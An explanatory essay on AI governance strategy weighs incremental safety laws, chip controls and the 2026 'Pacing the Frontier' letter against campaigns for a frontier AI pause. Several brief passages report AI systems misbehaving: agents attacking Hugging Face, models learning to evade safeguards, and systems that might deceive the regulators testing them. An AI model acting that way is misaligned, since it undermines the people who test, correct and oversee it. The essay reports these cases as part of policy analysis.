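# Smaller AI safety measures or a large pause: whether incremental policy helps or hinders a major slowdown

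## What is in dispute, and the measures it concerns

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the more capable ones that companies are training to replace them. Some researchers, legislators and campaigners want governments to slow or stop its development because they fear that companies will build systems that people cannot control. No country has imposed such a halt, and people who want one disagree about what to work on until it becomes politically possible. Some would pass smaller safety laws first. Others would ask for the halt directly, because they think there is no time to spare for smaller laws.

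At the end of 2026, a campaigner can find concrete examples of both options. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring a transparency bill back to the Utah legislature in its next session. The 2026 version covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. A law of this kind is achievable but far from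 guaranteed.

The same campaigner could instead join Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by popular online video creators, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Such a treaty would need an American president to negotiate it, two-thirds of the US Senate to consent to it, and China to sign it, none of which has happened. The Utah bill would let companies train whatever they liked as long as they published and reported. The treaty would limit what they could train, but a year of work on it may well produce no law.

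### Terms

A pause is a binding halt or strict limit on developing more capable frontier AI. It can be global, binding all the leading countries, or unilateral, binding one country or one company. Much public argument confuses the two. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten that includes real quotations, shows a supporter proposing a mutual agreement with China and an opponent repeatedly replying that a unilateral pause would give China the lead. PauseAI, a large activist group, asks primarily for a treaty that China also signs. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a halt, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everybody else.

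Pacing is a looser idea: deliberate control of the speed of frontier development, which need not involve stopping.

An incremental measure is a rule or programme that falls well short of a pause. Some are also enabling measures, meaning nobody could enforce a pause without them. A register of large chip clusters is the obvious example, since a government that does not know where the chips are cannot tell whether someone is training a forbidden model on them. Verification means any method one party to an agreement can use to check that another is keeping it.

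Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model and, by extension, the chips and data centres that supply it. Most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). That is why legislators write thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations into their bills. Compute controls are rules on the chips and data centres themselves: export limits, registration, location checks or caps.

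### The measures, from weakest to strongest

| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Frontier developers | Write and publish a plan for finding and limiting severe risks from their models |
| Whistleblower protection | Frontier developers | Refrain from punishing staff who report dangers, or face a lawsuit |
| Incident reporting | Frontier developers | Tell a public office about safety incidents within a fixed time |
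| Mandatory tests | Frontier developers, sometimes with a government testing body | Check models for dangerous abilities, usually before release |
| Independent audits | Frontier developers | Let an outside auditor examine whether they follow the law and their own safety plan |
| Chip export controls | Chip makers and sellers | Obtain a licence before selling advanced chips abroad, or refuse certain buyers |
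| Chip registration and location checks | Chip makers, cloud companies and owners of large clusters | Declare to a government which chips they hold and show where the chips are |
| Conditional pause | The companies or governments that agree to it | Stop training more capable models when a specified danger sign appears, and resume only with specified safeguards |
| Domestic moratorium | All frontier developers in one country | Stop advanced development until the law or a regulator allows it again |
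| Global halt | Governments of all leading AI countries | Stop the developers on their own territory and let the other parties check |

The order is rough. Export controls slow developers in countries that cannot buy the chips, but not domestic ones. A chip register slows nobody by itself, but it ranks high on the scale because a pause would depend on it. A conditional pause with a vague or distant trigger may restrain companies less than a good audit would.

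Real bills also combine measures from different levels. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending proposals, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development or use of a model where it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Lobbying for the bill therefore means lobbying for both modest duties and an emergency suspension power.

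Chip measures have advanced separately. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese buyers from purchasing the most advanced chips and would also bar them from using such chips remotely. They also report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This requirement is company policy, so Nvidia can drop it.

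Two American bills from 2026 come closer to a domestic moratorium. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* (Noor) reports that in March Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres. This would restrict future compute but leave companies free to train in the data centres they already have. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would restrict development itself. It would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) adds that the bill would direct the United States to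 pursue international agreements. As described, the American pause would end when the American regulator was ready, with the agreements pursued in parallel. Opponents of a unilateral pause can therefore cite this bill as an example, whatever PauseAI's own position is.

Small measures can also displace each other. A federal law can bar US states from making their own rules on the same subject, which is called preemption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the Utah bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the Act's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed exempting more protective state laws from preemption.

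### Three questions that people run together

Incremental campaigners and pause campaigners disagree about whether small measures make a pause more likely, which is a question about politics, and about where the next hour of advocacy should go, which depends on the alternatives. They can disagree about both even if they fully agree that a pause would be good. Whether a pause is desirable is a separate question that depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, how fast safety research moves, what rivals would do and what people would lose by waiting.

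A person can decide whether a pause is desirable and still not know what to campaign for, a distinction that slogans hide. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", but a reader may accept either claim without the other. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the risk of transformative AI arriving within a few years above 10% and says, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now", yet is less certain whether a partial pause would be good.

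The two camps disagree about how passing a weak measure affects the chances, politically, of passing a stronger one. Campaigners for incremental measures expect a ratchet effect, in which a measure is hard to reverse once legislators have passed it and makes the next, stricter one easier to pass. Their critics expect a complacency effect, in which a weak measure lowers the demand for a strong one because the problem seems to be under control. Both appeal to the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians regard as respectable to propose at a given time. According to the Mackinac Center, the Michigan think tank where the idea originated, the window depends less on politicians' own preferences than on what they can support without risking re-election.

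The Center illustrates the window with charter schools, an example that shows how hard such histories are to interpret. It called for charter schools in 1988, and Michigan passed a charter law in 1993. Bills to remove the cap on the number of schools failed between 1999 and 2002, but the state exempted high-performing schools from the cap in 2010, and the legislature voted to phase it out in 2011. An incremental campaigner will see each step making the next one easier, while a pause campaigner will see an organisation that kept arguing for more than the legislature was ready to give. The dates fit both readings, and they come from the Center's account of its own success.

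Two other mechanisms make the prediction harder. One is the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. A pause campaign may therefore change a transparency bill's chances even if it never wins a pause. The other is a warning shot, an AI incident that falls short of catastrophe but is alarming enough to change what governments are willing to do. If warning shots drive policy, earlier laws may matter mainly for what they let governments see and do when an incident happens.

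The question of effort is about marginal contribution, which is the difference one more unit of an advocate's money or time makes compared with its best other use. A transparency law could make a pause somewhat more likely and still be the wrong thing to work on, if the same hours would do more elsewhere. The answer also varies with the task and the person. An organisation can sign a letter supporting a state bill in an afternoon, but if its staff spend a year lobbying for that bill, they can't spend that time lobbying for anything else. Someone with friends in the Utah Senate should probably do different work from someone who can organise a march.

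### From the open letter to the slowdown calls of 2026

The modern form of the argument dates from March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio (MIT Technology Review, *What's changed since the “pause AI” letter six months ago*, 2023), but the laboratories carried on training.

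The demand for a pause was less all-or-nothing than its reputation, since the signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, auditing and certification, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In its published answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute accepted that these measures would take longer than six months, but argued that the call for a pause could direct political will towards them. This reverses the ratchet argument, because the large demand helps the smaller ones. Nine days after the letter's publication, the Institute could offer only thin evidence for this, which was that UNESCO had cited the letter while urging member states to move faster on a set of ethics principles.

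That autumn Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. The participants were longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future), forecasters and activists, all of whom thought AI was dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten review of the debate, sorts their positions into five groups.

Nobody defended the simple six-month pause of the open letter, although many participants had signed it. One reason was that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway. Another was compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so companies can jump ahead all at once when it ends instead of advancing in steps that researchers can study. The most careful companies could also lose their lead during a short pause. Supporters of a "surgical" pause answered that the halt should come just before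 dangerous AI and be slightly shorter than the lead over China. That advice is sensible if people can tell how close dangerous AI is and how long the lead is. David Manheim preferred a regulatory pause, which would halt development until an agency comparable to the US Food and Drug Administration can vet new frontier models. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, a position that appeals to people who expect advanced systems to deceive the regulators who test them.

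Nora Belrose argued against a pause. She predicted that illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would train their models on hardware abroad, that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories outside the agreement, possibly working remotely, and that legal companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would be hard to reverse, and pointed out that supposedly temporary moratoria, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, had become permanent. His objection bears on the later dispute because incremental campaigners hope that restrictions will be hard to reverse.

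Most of this discussion concerned whether a pause is desirable. Holly Elmore came closest to the question of effort when she argued that activists should give less attention to companies and regulators and more to the public, which was already hostile to AI. The participants agreed that a workable pause would depend on governments monitoring advanced chips and refusing to export them to countries that stayed out. Critics now count both measures among the half-steps, but in 2023 they were considered part of the pause itself. Manheim concluded afterwards that the terms used had misled people, and that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. If he was right, evidence should be able to change people's positions.

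The argument returned in 2026, this time with requests from inside the AI industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that this was not a call for a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry might have to pace itself. In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk endorsed it. Sanders called their position a start but not enough, as NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026) records, and urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty. Within two weeks he and his allies had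 unveiled the superintelligence ban, which would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and in one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, takes the result as a mandate for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development. The exit poll doesn't establish support for a moratorium, because it combines AI and data centres in a single answer, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same reply as one afraid of extinction. Krueger does cite other polls that he says show majority support for a pause. But the new majorities, which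 Lau and colleagues put at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

Still, campaigners' situation has changed since 2023. Krueger quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, who wants a pause on advanced AI development at the top of her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. An audit-and-reporting bill and a bill to halt frontier development will both come before that Congress in 2027 if their sponsors reintroduce them. Advocates for each would then be asking many of the same members for time.

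## The case for passing smaller measures first

Members of Congress and their staff rarely have time to work through a proposal in detail, so they rely on signals such as who else supports it and whether the people bringing it seem sensible. Trevor Levin, who writes on AI policy, used this to argue for small measures in an April 2024 post in *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), a thread he started on the Effective Altruism Forum the year before. He thinks the more effective people in Washington look for small wins, which are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. An advocate who opens with the ideal policy, planning to make concessions later, may make the policy and everyone associated with it look unreasonable.

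Levin thought AI safety advocates relied too much on the Overton window metaphor, because it obscures the risk that trying to widen the range of acceptable policies can narrow it instead. He acknowledged that he knew of little systematic evidence either way and that an ideal movement might use both strategies.

Tyler Johnston replied that most of the evidence Levin wanted probably doesn't exist, but gave some reasons to think that large demands work. People's judgements tend to be pulled towards the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring, so a large demand could make a smaller one that follows seem moderate. People also hide opinions they believe are unpopular until somebody else speaks up, and lawmakers may be hiding worries about AI. Johnston also judged that research on radical flanks leaned towards showing that they help moderates. Levin called all this "pretty compelling".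 The evidence is still indirect, since Johnston's everyday example of anchoring was the inflated list price on Amazon, a very different situation from a senator deciding whose calls to return. A commenter called freedomandutility agreed with Levin's original position, arguing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants frontier AI development shut down, had "poisoned the well" by publicly discussing attacks on data centres.

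One reader with long experience of Washington disputed Levin's premise. This reader argued that the system rewards big demands, because Congress now passes fewer bills than in any modern period, and those it does pass are either transformative, like Obamacare, or huge must-pass packages that include many small proposals. Levin replied with the example of the farm lobby, which he said makes friends with everybody and has gradually built up enormous subsidies. The must-pass packages also support Levin's case, since a small provision can be added to one. Supporters of tighter chip rules were trying to do this with the annual defence bill in late 2026.

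Another reader had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about visitors who did not understand how decisions get made, and none complained that ideas were too radical. Levin replied that the two problems go together. Amending an existing export-control statute is simple, while creating an agency to license training runs is both radical and complicated, so its advocates have to know more and explain it better. This is probably the most useful part of the exchange for pause campaigners, because they can reduce this disadvantage by preparing.

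### How one measure might lead to the next

Levin's argument needs an explanation of why a small win makes the next one easier. Its supporters offer several, and American politics up to late 2026 provides a case for checking each one.

A law can create an office whose staff understand AI. Levin's example was the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Officials would gain the authority to collect information about frontier models and experience explaining it to the rest of government. A later law could then expand that office rather than create a new one.

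The history of federal cybersecurity policy supports his argument. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, traces a voluntary framework for managing cyber risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2014. Every federal agency already had a chief information officer responsible for security and an inspector general who audited that security each year. In 2016 officials rewrote the audit criteria to match the framework, and the agencies needed no new money or posts to follow it.

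The record is poorer for AI. The Trump administration rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight and turned the AI Safety Institute, which sat within NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre has since changed its name again. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A director appointed in April 2026 was gone within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.

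The office survived a change of government, and some people told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. But Congress can't learn much from research it never sees. Levin's mechanism depends on staff staying and being free to publish, and a small measure doesn't guarantee either.

Disclosure can have quicker effects. In August, little more than a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking to add language on containing models to the act. By December, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was working on a version with wider incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little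 human involvement.

So evidence of danger can make a bill stricter within months. The changes may also lose the bill support, since Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to them. And because the FRONTIER Act's own reporting duties were not yet law when the evidence came out, the episode shows what disclosure can do but not that a disclosure statute was necessary. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a global ban on superintelligent AI but accepts that published tests and whistleblower protections make alarming behaviour more likely to come to light. He is less hopeful about incident reporting, because an incident may never happen, may go unnoticed, or may happen too late.

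Early rules can also serve as trials. Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, gives an example of how quickly expert opinion can reverse. Two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted companies to train models on alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems do what people intend, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that companies should leave this research out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. If a legislature had required companies to include it, the law would now be enforcing a practice that many experts consider a mistake.

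NIST's framework is again the example of success. It began with a presidential order in 2013 and became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017. Agencies then had 90 days to explain how they were applying it, and risked cuts to their technology budgets if they did so badly. Several states later offered companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. Liu contrasts this with the failure of the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which started in 2012 as a voluntary code that the administration intended to turn into law. When a draft bill appeared in 2015, industry called it excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

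Liu attributes the difference to what the executive branch controlled. It could cut an agency's budget and set terms for its contractors, but it had no comparable power over Facebook or Google. Even now, private operators of critical infrastructure are free to ignore NIST's framework. Liu thinks the government buys enough AI to repeat the success, starting with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The order lets companies voluntarily submit an unreleased frontier model for federal review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

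That may well work for testing products the government wants to buy, but it seems a doubtful route to a pause, which would have to stop companies from training models for anyone. A company willing to give up federal contracts could keep training models, and the order forbids mandatory licensing. The privacy bill is the closer precedent, because a pause would need a statute that binds unwilling private companies.

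Working on a law also builds coalitions and reputations. Watney observes that a congressional staffer who helped with visa reform may be the person needed a year later for a bill on science funding. In November 2026 House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. They plan to help write AI bills and, when an AI system malfunctions, to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence services to find out why and advise Congress. After such a malfunction, they would listen to a campaigner who had spent 2026 helping them with reporting rules. But the caucus wants to curb AI's dangers while keeping American leadership, and a coalition formed around that aim could easily split over a halt.

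Finally, laws are hard to repeal, while the fate of Biden's orders shows how little protection anything short of a statute gives. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes one remedy, a bill by Obernolte that would put the federal AI standards centre into law and authorise its funding. By November Obernolte hoped the House would pass an AI bill before the Democratic majority arrives on 3 January 2027. That bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present allocation and more than the roughly $84 million Watney thinks it needs.

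The durability argument is awkward for safety campaigners because, if laws are hard to undo, people who want weak rules have good reason to pass them while they still can. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), whose headline means "Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation", describes such plans. A law's durability also depends on which government passed it. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would allow preemption of state AI laws for three years. Campaigners who rely on durability therefore have to check what a bill would prevent as well as what it would require.

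### Two plans that do not lead to a pause

Leicht and Watney both offer versions of the incremental programme, and neither of them is aiming at a pause.

Leicht's plan has three steps. Legislators first pass overlapping state, federal and international rules on transparency, safety reporting, coordination between companies and whistleblower protection, while governments hire people who can use the information. They then use what those rules reveal to help create a closely supervised market of independent assessors who can hold companies to their promises. The third step is a set of "surgical policy interventions", based on the assessors' findings, to correct specific market failures. Leicht considers the first step well under way and the second just begun. He thinks the whole plan could be in place within "months to years".

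The order matters because the plan postpones the most contentious decision until people know more. Leicht says he does not know what the third step should contain, and he does not believe anyone understands the technology's future well enough to say. He also denies that serious risks require a single decisive action. He sees hasty disruption of AI politics, including by pause campaigns, as the main threat to the plan.

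Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, puts more weight on institutions than on the order in which rules are passed. He wants institutions that can take in new facts, have the authority and skill to act on them, and keep mistakes fixable. He argues that people disagree about AI policy partly because they expect different futures, so the best investments are useful in many of them. His least controversial example is a properly funded federal testing centre. He would also like Congress to have more expertise of its own, and engineers to be able to move quickly between AI companies and government with the necessary security clearances. He also proposes an accident investigator, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, to reconstruct failures and near misses.

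His title comes from a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann rejected the grand solutions of his day, such as banning dangerous technologies, and put his hope in a long series of small measures. But Watney also writes that if evidence of danger arrives quickly, people should be ready within a couple of years to support interventions "that would seem radical today". These could include a pause, though he doesn't propose one.

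A pause campaigner could support almost everything in Leicht's first two steps and most of Watney's list, but would disagree with them about how to respond to the institutions' findings. Suppose independent assessors report that a company cannot reliably control its newest model. Leicht's plan would call for finding the defect in the market and correcting it with a narrow rule. Someone who thinks the whole field is unsafe would see the same report as grounds to stop training larger models everywhere. The two sides could work for years to secure the assessors' legal powers without discussing this disagreement, while writing provisions that decide it, such as whether an auditor's finding leads to a published report, a correction or a suspension.

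Agreement on the early steps is still useful because it gets laws passed. But a vote for an audit bill doesn't show support for the measures a pause campaigner hopes will follow. Dickens responds by welcoming weak laws when others propose them and putting his own effort into strong ones. He worries about "regulation fatigue", another name for the complacency effect, and found the evidence on whether small laws lead to large ones inconclusive.

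### How much time the argument needs

All of this assumes that advocates will have time to build on small wins. In the discussion of his note, Levin conceded that if they do not, it is better to take a 2% chance on the policy that would actually work. He thought this applied only to very short timelines of around three years. With five years available, he expected advocates to be better placed by 2029 if they had won a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026.

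Building up expert staff and learning from trials are the slowest of the mechanisms. NIST's framework took four years to get from a presidential order to a binding rule, even though the president already controlled the agencies involved, and the AI testing centre has lost leaders faster than it has built up expertise. Alarm among legislators doesn't make correcting a rule much faster, because companies have to comply for a while before anyone can see what went wrong. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI systems will begin improving themselves in a continuing loop within 12 to 24 months. He admits that there may not be a decade for trial and error, and suggests compressing the process into a few years, for instance by paying two or three organisations to pursue the same mission by different methods. That would shorten the experiments, but it wouldn't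 help legislators pass laws any faster.

Disclosure and coalitions need less time. The attack on Hugging Face showed this for disclosure, and a new caucus can form in the month of an election. Yet the FRONTIER Act has been before the House since the summer and still isn't law, so a legislature can be slow to act even when evidence arrives quickly. Durability takes no time to build, but it matters little if the decisive events happen before the next law passes.

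Somebody who expects ten more years can reasonably accept the whole argument. If there are only two, the argument still supports passing laws that expose dangerous behaviour and already knowing the right members of Congress when it is exposed. Hiring civil servants for a regulator that might act in 2031 would then be a poor use of an advocate's time. Levin's schedule has also slipped, since the executive order he offered as an early win in 2024 is no longer in force.

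### What if the ratchet does not stop?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett worried that AI regulation would keep tightening until it became an indefinite pause, whereas most critics of small measures fear that regulation will stop too soon. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%, defining it as legal limits with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

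A government could ban AI development deliberately, or it could extend a temporary ban. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett's third route is the buildup of regulations without a ban. American companies may legally build nuclear plants, but regulators kept adding requirements, and the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Watney, who favors small steps far more than Barnett's argument would support, concedes that nuclear rules went too far and made plants almost impossible to build for a generation.

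Barnett saw two reasons why AI rules might go the same way. If regulators ask companies to prove that a system is safe, the companies may not manage it for decades, because a system might hide its intentions even from close examination. Also, the longer a halt lasts, the more compute overhang grows, so governments that foresaw a jump in capabilities when the halt ended might keep extending it. He thought indefinite enforcement would probably require a world government with intrusive surveillance, since training costs keep falling and any country that defected could become very rich. He did not oppose all regulation, and was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and to licences for deploying powerful systems.

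The usual reply is that governments can lift a pause, and Barnett himself cited precedents. Biologists ended their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the American 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, was also temporary. One commenter expected commercial rivalry to end an AI pause too, because once the capability had spread to countries with lax rules, the others would feel pressed to resume, possibly in a worse race than before. David Manheim answered that safety research could continue during a halt and that regulators could permit particular kinds of system as experts found them safe. But he wanted strong restrictions on dangerous systems to last indefinitely, so he partly wanted the outcome that Barnett feared.

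These replies are hard to combine with the ratchet. Commercial pressure strong enough to end a global pause is presumably strong enough to weaken an audit law, and if audit laws are too firmly established for companies to remove, a pause may be as well. To hold both views, an incremental campaigner has to explain why a pause would be easier to undo than an audit law. One plausible reason is that a reporting office costs an AI company too little to make repeal worth a fight, while a halt costs it enough to justify lobbying every year. But if small measures last because they cost companies little, a campaigner can't assume that the strict ones at the end of the sequence will last equally well.

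Nuclear power remains the difficult case, because its rules were expensive and lasted anyway. Legislators who share Barnett's concern could specify in the law who may lift a restriction and on what evidence. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose partly does this by tying the end of its pause to a new regulator's review process. Barnett's objection would then apply to the review. If developers must prove a system is safe before the regulator lets them proceed, and nobody knows how to prove it, the formal end of the pause would change very little.

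## The case for building the means to pause before deciding to use them

Some people who would vote against a pause today still want governments to be able to impose one next year. A pause now would go badly because nobody has agreed how fast is too fast, neither the US nor China can check what the other's data centres are computing, and American companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law. These people want to solve such problems now and decide later whether to pause.

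People preparing for a pause support many of the same bills as the incremental campaigners, but they choose them differently. Levin and Watney look for measures that can pass and that make government more competent in general. Those preparing for a pause start with what a government would need to carry one out, which leads them mostly to enabling measures.

### The employees' letter

The best-known statement of this position is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter asks the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It argues that the leading companies believe they could be close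 to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list made on the first evening, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz gives 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison gives 1,324 soon afterwards. Nearly half of the first-day signatories worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

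Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that frontier development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter might one day lead to restraints on OpenAI, but it required nothing of the company for the time being.

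Mowshowitz wants stronger action than the letter requests, but he thinks its wording was masterful. The letter separates preparing to intervene from intervening, and it uses the word "pacing", which has fewer negative associations than "pause" or "shutdown". It also leaves out its signatories' worst fears, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of the danger to sign.

People with very different views signed this wording, as their comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't yet consider the current pace dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to one governments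 improvise in a crisis.

Campaigners therefore can't assume that all 1,300 signatories support a pause. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people would need "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace means. But the letter may be useful even if no tool is built. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Engineers who privately worry about the race now know that engineers at rival companies worry too, and their employers also know this.

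### What an unused tool is worth

In her comment on the letter, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, gave the fullest argument for preparing. She wrote that deliberate pacing is a heavy-handed measure that people may never need, but that they can't safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. She argued that building the capacity leaves the decision open, and that without tools "there will be no choice at all".

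Economists call the benefit she describes option value: the worth of being able to do something later, whether or not one ends up doing it. A rough version of the calculation shows what it depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the world turns out to need a slowdown, and *q* the chance that governments would then use the tools they had. Let *B* be how much better a prepared slowdown would turn out than whatever governments would do without preparation. Preparing costs *C* in every case, and *H* is the expected harm from governments misusing the tools or using them when there is no need. Preparation is worthwhile if

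*p* × *q* × *B* > *C* + *H*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10% and *q* is 20%. Preparation is then worthwhile as long as its costs and expected harms total less than 2% of the benefit. That condition is easy to meet if the benefit includes a better chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which is why people with very different estimates of the danger could sign the same letter.

But the usual comparison with cheap insurance leaves out *H*. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote in his comment that many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI in a few hands. He signed anyway because he expected a mechanism designed in a hurry to be worse. Barnett would probably put *H* higher still. If he is right that a pause could become permanent and require intrusive surveillance, building the means to pause is already risky.

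The other difficulty is that *q* may be low. If nobody decides in advance to use the means to pause, they may stay unused, because whichever government has them when the danger comes will face the same rivals and lobbyists as today. Donald Trump has already rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If *q* is close to zero, the option has almost no value, however large the danger.

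One reply is that the tools would themselves raise *q*. If a president refuses to slow down because China might carry on, he has less reason to refuse once inspectors can tell him whether it has. This seems right for leaders held back by distrust, but the tools would not persuade a leader who simply wants to win.

Another reply is to decide in advance when a pause must start. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, supported this kind of conditional pause in 2023, and Krueger's plan also begins with one. The trigger might be a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Someone who thinks current models are harmless can accept the same rule as someone who fears them, because they disagree only about when the trigger will be met. The rule also requires much of what the letter asks for, such as reliable tests and a way to check that everybody has stopped.

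Shah signed the 2026 letter, but it has no trigger, so in this respect it asks for less than a conditional pause. That probably helped it attract signatures, but it also left *q* up to whoever is in office. A trigger that a company sets for itself only partly solves this, because the company can rewrite it, whereas changing a trigger in a statute takes another vote.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls what all these people want to build "capability restraint", meaning the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. He signed the letter with a comment linking to his March 2026 essay on restraining AI development for the sake of safety. The term is useful because it covers both the equipment for a pause and the willingness to use it. A country has little capability restraint if it has a complete chip register but a government that would never act on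 it, or if its government is willing to act but doesn't know where the chips are.

### Preparing without regret

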